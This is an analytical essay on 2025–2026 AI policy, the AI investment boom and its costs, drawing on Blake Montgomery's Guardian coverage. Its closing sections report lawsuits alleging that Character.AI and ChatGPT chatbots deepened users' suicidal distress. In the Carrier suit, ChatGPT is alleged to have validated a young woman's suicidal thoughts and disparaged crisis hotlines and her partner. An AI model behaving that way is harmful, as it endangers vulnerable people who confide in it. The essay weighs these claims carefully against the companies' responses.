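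Opponents think these controls help China. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". The argument about exports is plausible, since a foreign customer who cannot buy the American model may well buy a Chinese one. The argument about innovation is harder to accept because, as Montgomery noted in his May analysis, Chinese developers already submit their models for review under stricter rules, and Washington still regards them as dangerous competitors. A thirty-day test is therefore unlikely to determine which country leads in AI.

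### The September accord and the states

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, explained in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

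The accord is evidence against the simplest version of the June reading, since a government that cared only about growth would not have asked for auditors. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and they have promised to meet the deadline but are not legally required to.

The binding rules have come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens that deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison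 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws make it hard to say that American AI policy as a whole reflects the wishes of a few rich men. Illinois and New York passed or kept their laws after Trump told the Justice Department to fight such laws, and California passed its law even though many of the donors live there. The industry's influence may show more in how mild the laws are. SB 53 dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement that SB 1047 would have imposed. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1m, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

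### After the midterms

In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won races across the country, helped by anger over datacenters and fear of AI. The president's party nearly always loses seats in midterms, so Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, probably reads too much into the result in calling it a "wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview". But it was certainly bad for the tech executives. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion article, says that they and their companies put hundreds of millions of dollars into both parties and largely lost.

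Their spending was more cautious than their public behaviour. Altman and Zuckerberg had gone to the White House for the accord five weeks before the vote. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026) summarises the view that access to the president and a say in their own regulation had blinded them to "basic political math". Most companies stay friendly with both parties because their projects have to outlast any one administration.

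A Guardian comment piece of 9 November described Musk and the other "tech bros" as having banked on Trump and lost. Within days, *Big Tech's Left Turn* (Passantino, 2026) described moguls who were "suddenly changing their tune". By the end of the month, Musk was saying he was "not MAGA", according to The Week's *Tech oligarchs* (2026). It is unclear whether Montgomery wrote the Guardian piece or the October edition of TechScape headlined "The dangers of letting tech billionaires shape our world", so neither can be treated as Montgomery's own view.

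The executives seem less powerful than TechScape has suggested, because if they controlled the government, they would not have to change sides to court whoever won an election. They could still get much of what they want this way. Many of the Democrats who take office in January attacked AI companies in their victory speeches, but some may no longer want binding rules after a year of calls from the same executives.

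## Who bears the costs of the AI boom

Montgomery had been writing about how the AI boom hurts ordinary people well before voters turned against datacenters in November 2026. In Montgomery's account, the gains go to a few companies and their owners, while much of the harm falls on workers who lose their jobs, shoppers who pay more for a laptop, people who live near datacenters, and vulnerable people who confide in chatbots.

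### DeepSeek and the case for spending less

In January 2025 OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500bn on AI infrastructure in the US. Meta said the same week that its capital expenditure for the year would be as much as $65bn. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that began as a hedge fund's side project, had released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. In that month's edition on DeepSeek, Montgomery wrote that American companies had promised enormous sums just as a cheap Chinese model cast doubt on their dominance.

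Investors had the same worry, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589bn in market value, although its shares rose by about 9% the next day. Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's statement that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, for less than $6m. Mok explains in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576m. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, as well as the price of the chips DeepSeek owned. Mok estimates that 10,000 of its older Nvidia chips alone would have cost close to $80m. The $6m is therefore not comparable to Meta's $65bn, which is spending on infrastructure rather than on training a single model.

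Cheaper AI also doesn't necessarily mean less spending. Mok mentions the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption because people find more uses for it. Investors came to accept this view. Nvidia was worth roughly $3.5tn before the DeepSeek shock in January 2025 and more than $5tn at its peak in October 2026. The higher share price doesn't prove that the spending was wise, but the boom continued for at least 20 months after the shock.

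In July 2026, Montgomery returned to Chinese competition in "Headaches for Silicon Valley", an edition on how China was narrowing the American lead in AI. It covered capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. A business that downloads one still needs chips to run it, so free models are a bigger threat to companies that sell access to their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, than to Nvidia.

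They also complicate Montgomery's account of who gains. If competition keeps prices low, much of the benefit goes to the people and businesses that use AI, and hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots without paying. But a company that gives its models away can stop doing so. Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, and this time it did not release the weights.

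### From a slump to a rout

Chip shares fell sharply in June 2026. On 23 June the memory-chip maker Micron lost more than 13%, amid what Michigan Public (2026) described as doubts about whether the AI spending boom was worth it. A strong sales forecast then sent Micron's shares to a record, but South Korea's main index fell 5.8% that Friday. Montgomery's edition on the episode described a slump but not a crash, which was right at the time. Advisor Perspectives (2026) noted that shares in memory-chip makers were still up more than 200% for the year, and Nvidia did not peak until October.

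The fall in November was much worse. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5tn, in the largest IPO ever. It raised a total of $119.5bn, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. The next day Nvidia fell 14% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.3%. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reported that Anthropic closed that day at $88.91. Investors who had received shares at the offer price of $83 were still 7% ahead, but anyone who had bought at the first day's high of $115.10 had lost 23%.

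This supports Montgomery's view of how the boom divides its rewards, since large institutions usually get most of the shares at the offer price and small investors buy later on the open market. The Guardian put the combined wealth of Anthropic's seven co-founders at $180bn, according to a headline or summary collected by RSS Parrot, an automated feed. Most of that is presumably in shares, so the founders also lose money when the price falls, but they remain very wealthy.

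By 20 November the Nasdaq was 17.9% below its level of 6 October and the broader S&P 500 was 11.6% below. Both falls counted as a "correction", usually defined as a drop of more than 10% from a recent high. In the much larger dotcom crash, the Nasdaq lost about 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. It would be reasonable to say the AI bubble had burst if shares stayed down for a year or more while companies cut their capital expenditure because customers wouldn't pay enough to justify it.

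The cut in spending is the more reliable part of that test, because shares can fall for other reasons. Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5% in six weeks, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was leaving after a scandal, and Reuters had reported that US regulators were investigating its accounting. Nvidia had also just reported runaway demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. On that evidence, the bubble, if there is one, had not burst by 20 November. But Nvidia's sales are imperfect evidence of demand, because it also invests in the AI industry, and some of its customers may be paying with money it gave them.

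Debt would determine how far the damage spread. Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, argued during an earlier sell-off, apparently in late 2025, that credit had driven all the major financial crises of the past 50 years. "We're not seeing that in AI yet," he said in City AM's *Tech stocks fall again as AI bubble fears mount*. A year later there was more reason to worry. Bomey listed tightening credit among the causes of the November rout, and the Guardian called CoreWeave, which rents out datacenter capacity, "debt-laden". If companies like CoreWeave default, the losses could reach pension funds and people who never chose to bet on AI.

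### Jobs and chips

In the April 2026 edition on the Musk trial, Montgomery also covered layoffs at Meta and voluntary employee buyouts at Microsoft, while both companies were spending far more on AI infrastructure. Montgomery saw a wider shift in the industry, with companies putting computing ahead of people.

Even large layoffs don't save enough to pay for the chips behind the AI boom. A company that cut 10,000 jobs, each costing it $400,000 a year, would save $4bn a year, about 6% of what Meta budgeted for capital expenditure in 2025. Layoffs on that scale may still reassure investors that the company is controlling its costs.

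The companies prefer to talk about productivity. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 that a single very talented person could complete projects that used to need big teams. This may well be true of programming, and if it is, the jobs are unlikely to come back when spending slows. But a company that sells AI, or hopes to, also benefits from explaining its layoffs this way. Meta and Microsoft both hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut staff anyway, so we can't tell from the announcements alone how many jobs AI replaced.

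### Dearer electronics

Montgomery's argument about consumers is easier to check. The May 2026 edition, "AI costs are coming to consumers", predicted that datacenters' demand for memory chips would raise the price of electronics. Phones and laptops also need memory, and manufacturers can't quickly build more factories, so when Google, Microsoft and Meta buy more chips, everyone else pays more. By late June Microsoft and Apple had raised prices, and Advisor Perspectives linked the increases to AI.

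The prediction came true within weeks, and people pay the higher prices whether or not they use AI. The industry can fairly answer that strong demand raises prices in any market, and that high prices encourage manufacturers to expand. But new memory factories take years to build. In the meantime, much of the extra money goes to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, so "big tech" is a slightly misleading name for the companies that benefit.

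In November Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned that booming demand for AI would force the most powerful central banks to raise interest rates. That cost would be less visible than a more expensive laptop, but it could be larger for a family that has to make higher mortgage payments every month.

### Power and emissions

In July 2026 Montgomery wrote about rising emissions in "Big tech's lofty climate goals wrecked by energy-hungry AI". The machine-made summary on *Blake Montgomery* puts the increases at 25% for Google and 16% for Amazon. The International Energy Agency expects the world's datacenters to produce 70% more carbon emissions by 2030. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the agency also expects their electricity use to double. Together, the forecasts imply that the power will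 get somewhat cleaner, but not nearly fast enough to offset the growth.

Technology companies often reply that their systems are becoming more efficient. Google said in August 2025 that the energy needed for a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot had fallen 33-fold in a year. Google's emissions rose anyway. After DeepSeek, Nvidia's investors took comfort in the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use, but that increase is bad for the climate.

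Neighbours of datacenters complain about noise, water use and pressure on the electricity grid. That July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale datacenters, the very large kind that AI and cloud companies build. She said the state needed time to write environmental and energy standards. Trump objected that New York would lose jobs and other states would benefit.

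He was probably right that some projects would move. The loss of jobs is a weaker objection, because a datacenter employs many people during construction but comparatively few once it is running. A project that moves also takes its noise and demand for power with it, so a state's residents can reasonably prefer to lose it. Moving a project does little for the climate, since a datacenter in Ohio pollutes the same atmosphere. A moratorium is mainly a way for neighbours to bargain, and it seems to be working. Voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums in November, according to Bomey, and the Australian company NextDC promised after protests in Melbourne to keep future datacenters away from homes.

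### Megan Garcia and Character.AI

The gravest harm in Montgomery's coverage is the harm that chatbots may do to people in distress. In October 2024 Montgomery reported that Megan Garcia, of Florida, was suing Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. The Guardian's headline began "Mother says AI chatbot led her son to kill himself". Setzer had spent months talking to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*.

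Garcia alleged that Character.AI had designed an addictive and dangerous product, marketed it to children, and made her son's depression worse. The company said it was heartbroken by his death but denied the allegations. Garcia also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders. Google said it had only licensed Character.AI's technology and owned no stake in the company.

Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as protected speech and let most of the case continue. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that worked on Garcia's suit, notes that the claim against Google for aiding Character.AI's alleged wrongdoing also survived. That autumn Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

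In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, the companies agreed to settle it along with several similar suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). That period ended in April, and it is unclear whether they finalised the agreement. The agreement is not an admission that the chatbot caused Setzer's death, since companies also settle for other reasons, such as avoiding publicity and legal fees.

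### Kristie Carrier and OpenAI

Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 11 June 2026 over the death of her 24-year-old daughter Alice. Montgomery covered the suit for the Guardian. Carrier alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, and that OpenAI's safety systems never ended a conversation or passed one to a human reviewer. According to a Reuters report carried by FBC News, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), she also alleges that the chatbot validated those thoughts and criticised crisis hotlines and Alice's partner.

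Carrier's claims include wrongful death, defective design, negligence and practising psychotherapy without a licence, according to Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*. The group represents Carrier, so its account gives her side of the case. She wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm. OpenAI responded that Alice had been using an older model, that it trains its models to direct people who express suicidal intent towards help, and that it keeps improving its safeguards.

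Her case is one of many. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33. It is unclear whether Carrier's is formally among them, though many of her lawyers' other cases are. No jury appears to have decided any of them.

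The main legal dispute is about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, whereas someone suing over a service generally has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families reply that OpenAI chose to make ChatGPT emotionally intimate, and that this choice is a design defect. Even if OpenAI wins this dispute, it would still have to answer the negligence claims.

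### Did the chatbots cause the deaths?

A lawsuit is a good way to establish what happened in a particular case. Lawyers can obtain the full conversations, internal emails and test results, and can question under oath the people who decided when to release a model. If OpenAI knew that its safeguards failed in long conversations and released the model anyway, the public is most likely to find out through a trial.

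Causation is harder to prove. A California jury has to decide only whether the company's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death, even if there were other factors. OpenAI disputed that its conduct was such a factor in the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family also sued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

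That defence is incomplete, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline and then spend an hour agreeing that life is hopeless. A badly designed product is also most likely to harm someone who was already at risk. But the earlier risk makes it very difficult to know whether he would have lived without ChatGPT, and a verdict either way would not remove that uncertainty.

We also can't tell from 33 lawsuits how often chatbots do harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. Others may be alive because it persuaded them to call someone, but the lawsuits leave them out because their families have no reason to sue.

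*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

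A purpose-built chatbot can apparently help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more in the half who received Therabot immediately than in the half on a waiting list. But clinicians had helped to design Therabot and staff monitored its conversations, so the result offers little reassurance about confiding in a general chatbot. Neither study was nearly large enough to measure an effect on suicide.

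States may not need to settle the question of cause. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. In such consumer protection cases, a state generally has to prove that the company misled the public, not that its product caused a particular death. OpenAI's internal research on distressed users could matter more in these cases than any one family's chat logs.
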